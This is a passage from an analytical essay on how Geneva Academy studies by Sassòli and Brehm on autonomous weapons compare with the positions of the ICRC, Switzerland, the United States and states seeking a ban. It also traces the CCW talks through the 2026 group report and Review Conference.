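A serious objection to raising all this at the CCW is that, as Brehm acknowledged, the convention deals with weapons as means of warfare. Its preamble refers to rules that apply in armed conflict. A 2001 amendment extended the convention to civil wars but expressly left out riots and other internal disturbances. The 2015 mandate, which UNODA reproduces, tied the discussion of autonomous weapons to "the objectives and purposes of the Convention". On this view, police robots should be discussed at the Human Rights Council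 instead.

Brehm replied that IHL would never be the only law governing these weapons, and often not even the main one. Human rights law continues to apply during armed conflict where IHL does not displace it, so delegates who ignored it would misstate the law of war itself. Sellers were also offering the same products for use in war and outside it, such as sentries for military bases, airports and power plants. In 2015, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control asked delegates to consider uses outside war before these became loopholes.

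In practice, human rights did come up at the meetings. Chile wrote a paper on human rights and ethics for the 2015 meeting. The US delegation said in its CCW statement of 16 April 2015 that human rights and national law would play "a vital role" in discussions of law enforcement and of border or crowd control.

Brehm's reply works well for discussion and for force used during a war, but less well for peacetime policing, because putting a topic on the agenda does not widen the convention's scope. A CCW protocol could restrict the border gun during the war, but the state would need another source of law for the three people at the fence.

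### The side event of November 2017

When the study came out in May 2017, Brehm told the Geneva Academy that governments were considering whether to adopt additional law, and mentioned two motions in the Swiss parliament for an international ban on fully autonomous weapons. She had written the study to support the multilateral talks on possible regulation, and the side event that November gave her a chance to present it to delegates.

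Lewis, the other panellist, had written *War-Algorithm Accountability* (2016) with Gabriella Blum and Naz Modirzadeh at Harvard. They asked how to hold people accountable for algorithms used in war, whether or not the algorithm is part of a weapon. Brehm had raised a related difficulty in her study. The CCW usually regulates physical objects, but the sensors, software and gun of an autonomous system can be in different places, so it may be unclear where the weapon begins and ends.

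The panel has no official record, so the two studies are the better guide to the speakers' views. Similar questions came up in the official sessions the next day. Acheson (2017) found in *Losing control* that the speakers on military effects were generally more enthusiastic about autonomous weapons than those on law and ethics. Terminology was a common theme, and one disputed term was "autonomy", which France had recommended to Brehm's panel in 2015 as more specific than "meaningful human control".

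## How do these positions compare with those of the Red Cross and of states?

Sassòli's conclusion is closest to that of the United States, which also relies on existing law to govern autonomous weapons, though his conditions are stricter. Brehm's position is closer to those of the ICRC and the states that want a treaty. The text that governments adopted in September 2026 requires human judgement but omits much of what distinguished Brehm's argument, especially human rights law.

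### The Red Cross moves towards a treaty

In May 2014 the ICRC asked delegates to focus on the "critical functions" of weapons already in service as well as imagined ones. One of the six questions in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014) was whether armies could do the same tasks by remote control, in which case autonomy might be unnecessary. That possibility weakens Sassòli's argument that a robot can hold its fire because no soldier's life is at risk, since a remotely operated machine can do the same with a human in charge.

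A year later the ICRC said it was not calling for a ban or a moratorium, but it had "serious doubts" that autonomous weapons could comply with IHL outside the narrowest scenarios and simplest environments. This position is close to Sassòli's interim advice and the Academy's 2014 briefing.

By April 2016 the ICRC wanted states to agree on limits. Its *Autonomous weapons* (2016) linked control over existing weapons to their predictability and to restrictions on task, target, place and time. The paper left open whether control during development and deployment could make up for little or no control once the weapon was operating. Sassòli and Brehm disagree on much the same question.

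The ICRC called for new binding rules in May 2021. It recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and banning the use of any autonomous weapon against people. It wanted to regulate the rest, including by limiting their targets and where and how long they are used, and by requiring human supervision. In October 2023 its president and the UN Secretary-General jointly asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026.

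In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) again proposed a ban on weapons designed or used to target humans directly. It also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature". A tank is a military objective by nature, while a bridge becomes one only through its use, location or intended purpose. The restriction would therefore remove much of the updating that Sassòli thought necessary for telling lawful targets from unlawful ones. Proportionality would still be a problem, because a tank can be parked beside a block of flats.

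The proposed ban on targeting people goes further than either Academy author did in the work they brought to the CCW. Sassòli would have let an autonomous weapon attack declared hostile forces if the machine could recognise surrender, and Brehm would have allowed automatic fire at soldiers under close supervision.

### Switzerland, the United States and the states that wanted a ban

Switzerland called its position a "compliance-based approach". In its working papers of 2016 and 2017, it started from the duties that IHL already imposes and considered what people, machines and procedures would need to do to fulfil them. Its broad working definition included weapons that took over only some of a human's legally regulated tasks. It hoped that states would spell out the existing law first, then identify good practice and technical standards. Given the technology of the time, Switzerland found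 it hard to conceive of a weapon that could reliably meet every IHL duty without any human control.

The approach allows governments to discuss what a lawful attack requires before they agree on what counts as autonomous. But governments also disagree about what the law requires, as they did over proportionality in 2014, and a shared commitment to compliance can conceal that disagreement.

The United States calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase from Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. The directive requires the department to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise that judgment, and to test the weapons realistically and review their legality. The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) gives the example of a counter-drone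 system under heavy attack, which may need less human input in real time than a munition circling over a city.

US delegates argue that IHL already requires human judgement in distinction, proportionality and precautions, that commanders remain accountable, and that a fixed standard of control would handicap their forces against opponents without one. In March 2026 they rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Brehm and the United States agree that the law requires human judgement, but disagree on whether a commander can exercise enough of it before the weapon starts selecting targets. The US wording can fit different weapons and settings, but it gives outsiders little basis for assessing a particular attack.

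By April 2016 fourteen states, including Pakistan, Cuba, Egypt, Mexico and the Holy See, had called for a ban, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Some objected in principle to letting a machine decide who dies. Pakistan also feared that states would go to war more readily if they did not have to risk their own soldiers. Better target recognition would not address either objection, and might strengthen the second by making the weapons more useful.

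The demand became more specific in 2018, when Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding instrument to secure meaningful human control over the weapons' critical functions. Many governments came to favour banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the others, a position the ICRC also adopted in 2021.

### The positions side by side

| Position | Is the weapon unlawful in itself? | Does existing law require human control? | Does human rights law count? | Is a new treaty needed? |
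|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sassòli, 2014 | No | People must set limits and be able to predict the weapon, but need not be present at the attack | Outside his main argument | He asked for agreed clarifications, not a ban |
| Brehm, 2017 | No specific rule forbids it | Yes: frequent control over each attack in war, personal engagement in every use of force elsewhere | Yes, often more than IHL | She saw merit in a preventive ban |
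| ICRC, 2015–2016 | Not as a class | Yes, to a degree that states still had to settle | Its opening statements dealt with IHL and the Martens Clause | Not yet, but states should agree on limits |
| ICRC, since 2021 | Not as a class, but it wants to ban some types | Yes, though new rules should make the limits explicit | Its proposals centre on armed conflict | Yes |
| Switzerland, 2016–2017 | No | In practice yes, given the technology | Its papers centre on IHL | Left open; clarify existing law first |
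| United States | No | It requires human judgement, not a separate standard of control | Its case rests on IHL, though in 2015 it told the CCW that human rights would matter in discussions of law enforcement and border control | No |
| States seeking a ban, 2014–2016 | Views differed, but all wanted a ban | Views differed | Some raised it, including Chile | Yes |

The two Academy authors agree on more than the table shows. Both start from human duties, and both would accept a short, supervised attack on tanks in an empty desert.

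If tests showed that a weapon distinguished fighters from civilians more reliably than soldiers do, Sassòli would have a reason to permit wider use, but Brehm would not, because she does not think that a correct classification amounts to a legal judgement. A month of faultless operation would not satisfy her either if nobody had checked whether the circumstances or the applicable law had changed.

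Sassòli's argument is more open than Brehm's to evidence about how well the weapons perform, but it also depends more on technology that did not exist when he wrote. Brehm does not rely on such technology. However, she has to explain why a person who can be tired, frightened or mistaken should make the decision even if a machine would harm fewer civilians. She can answer that the law gives that duty to people, but she and her opponents disagree about whether people can fulfil it in advance.

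### From guiding principles to the text of 2026

In 2019 the GGE adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles, under which IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons and people cannot pass their responsibility to machines. The CCW's Sixth Review Conference in 2021 extended the talks without opening negotiations. In its 2023 report, the group added that states should limit a weapon's targets and the duration and scope of its operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

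Later in 2023 the CCW's parties asked the group for a "set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The wording left open whether the result would be a treaty. Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, who chaired the group, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it after each round of talks. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that a year later more than 70 states supported using the text as a basis for negotiations.

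The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contained several ideas also found in the Academy's work. It stated that IHL imposes obligations on states and individuals, "not on machines", a premise Sassòli and Brehm shared. A human would assess the legal obligations, as Brehm wanted. Users would have to be able to anticipate and limit the weapon's effects, partly by restricting targets, duration, area and the number of engagements. This is part of what Sassòli meant by predictability. The draft also repeated the Martens Clause but did not settle whether the clause alone can prohibit a weapon.

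The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The Dutch foreign minister said 128 states had joined the consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one or more weapons and technological components "operating together", capable of identifying, selecting and lethally engaging a target without an operator's intervention. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari welcomes the agreement but warns that the word "capable" could extend the description to a distant sensor merely because it may feed data to such a weapon. States might then have to review that sensor as part of a weapon. Brehm raised the same difficulty in 2017, when she asked where a system with scattered parts begins and ends.

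In den Bosch explained on the last day that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. According to the United Nations transcript, he also distinguished a category of targets from a particular group that the attackers have identified. A weapon set to look for tanks would be covered, because it selects which tanks to attack. If officers had already chosen a particular tank formation, the weapon might not be covered. The requirement that a system be lethal also excludes machines that can only injure people or block their way, although Brehm had argued that these threaten rights too.

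### What the adopted text kept and dropped

The adopted report kept a requirement that the chair described as "control and human judgment" when he presented the report. Shortly before the adoption, Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegates to apply "human" to both nouns. In the chair's phrase, "human" modifies only "judgment", and this wording is easier to reconcile with the United States' refusal to accept "human control".

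Türkiye stated for the record that the wording creates no legal standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant, direct human control. It also understood the text to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised earlier. This is one state's interpretation, but it shows that a government could join the consensus while rejecting Brehm's test for combat. The Turkish reading fits better with Sassòli's idea that people can set the parameters beforehand.

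Brehm's position had the least success on human rights. The December draft had called for compliance with "international law, in particular IHL", which allowed for other bodies of law. The final text narrowed this to IHL, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). In den Bosch described the requirement as compliance with international law "applicable in armed conflict". Brehm could reply that human rights law still applies in war, but under either description the requirement would not protect people who approach the border gun in her example in peacetime.

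Human Rights Watch also regretted the absence of references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Sassòli had made predictability a condition of his whole argument. The chair's account still requires that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects, but an erratic weapon could meet that requirement if the commander understood that it was erratic. Without explainability and traceability, little remains of Brehm's demand that officials be able to explain why an algorithm selected a particular person.

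The text also omitted the December draft's references to ethics, design and development. Omitting design and development matters for the programmers Sassòli discusses, because they may finish their work years before a war.

Sassòli's most optimistic claim, that robots might respect the law better than soldiers, does not appear in the December draft. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a similar claim made by Russia in September, that the weapons could bring big advantages under IHL. Russia opposed new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Sassòli's argument does not support that much discretion, since he required an assessment of every attack and advised tight limits until the technology improved.

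### The Review Conference of November 2026

Austria told the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and that another mandate limited to deliberation would solve nothing. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in October Austria joined Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing 25 days of negotiations in 2027. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. Halfway through the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

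The conference opened on 16 November and ended early on Saturday, 21 November, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about two in the morning on the final night, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

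States therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they have yet to decide. Løvold plainly favours a treaty, but the news agency report that CNA published as *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weaker outcome to American and Russian opposition. A non-binding instrument could give Sassòli the clarifications he wanted, but it would not meet the ICRC's demand for binding rules. Any party can still block a stronger result.

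### What influence can be shown?

Sassòli, one of the Academy's authors, spoke at the ICRC's March 2014 meeting, but the ICRC did not adopt his optimism about what machines could do. When it reported the meeting's highlights to the CCW that May, it stressed that programming a machine to make the qualitative judgements that IHL requires was impossible at the time and unlikely in the foreseeable future.

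The ICRC did not name anyone from the Academy in its opening statements of 2014, 2015 and 2016. The December 2025 draft cites no authors, so the absence of Academy names there proves little, and even a citation would show only that a drafter knew the work. For the 2026 sessions, UNODA lists working papers from Egypt, Türkiye, the ICRC and the Human Flag Association, but no paper or side event from the Academy.

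Similar ideas are also weak evidence of the Academy's influence, because several organisations developed them at the same time. The ICRC was already linking control to limits on place and time in April 2016, a year before Brehm's study. Article 36, with Brehm's help, had been promoting meaningful human control for even longer. If her ideas reached the rolling text, they may have come through the campaign just as easily as through the Academy.

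The Academy had a closer connection to Switzerland, whose government supported its 2014 briefing before developing a compliance-based approach. The briefing could have contributed to that approach, or the foreign ministry's lawyers could have reached the same position independently. Despite the funding, the Academy's work did not always match the Swiss position. Switzerland called meaningful human control an ethical matter in 2015, and its foreign ministry then supported a study in which Brehm gave the phrase a legal basis. Drafting records or testimony from a Swiss official could show whether either study influenced the government's position.

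### Later work with the ICRC

The Academy's best-documented cooperation with the ICRC is a report they published in 2024 on AI in military decisions to use force, by Anna Greipl of the Academy with Neil Davison and Georgia Hinds of the ICRC. Davison had sat on Brehm's CCW panel nine years earlier. The report deals with software that analyses information or recommends a course of action while a human formally decides, which is a different use of AI from autonomous weapons. One risk it discusses is that people may trust the software's output too readily.

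Such software can fall outside the CCW's description of an autonomous weapon because a person still approves the attack, but the problem is close to Brehm's. During the war in Gaza, Israel's Lavender system produced tens of thousands of potential human targets, and operators reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each before authorising a strike (the Lieber Institute's article discusses the case). This left them little time to question the system's recommendations, even though a human was involved every time.

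Leif Monnett's research brief for the Academy, also from 2024, addressed proliferation. Proliferation depends partly on who can obtain the weapons, and rules on lawful use do not control that.
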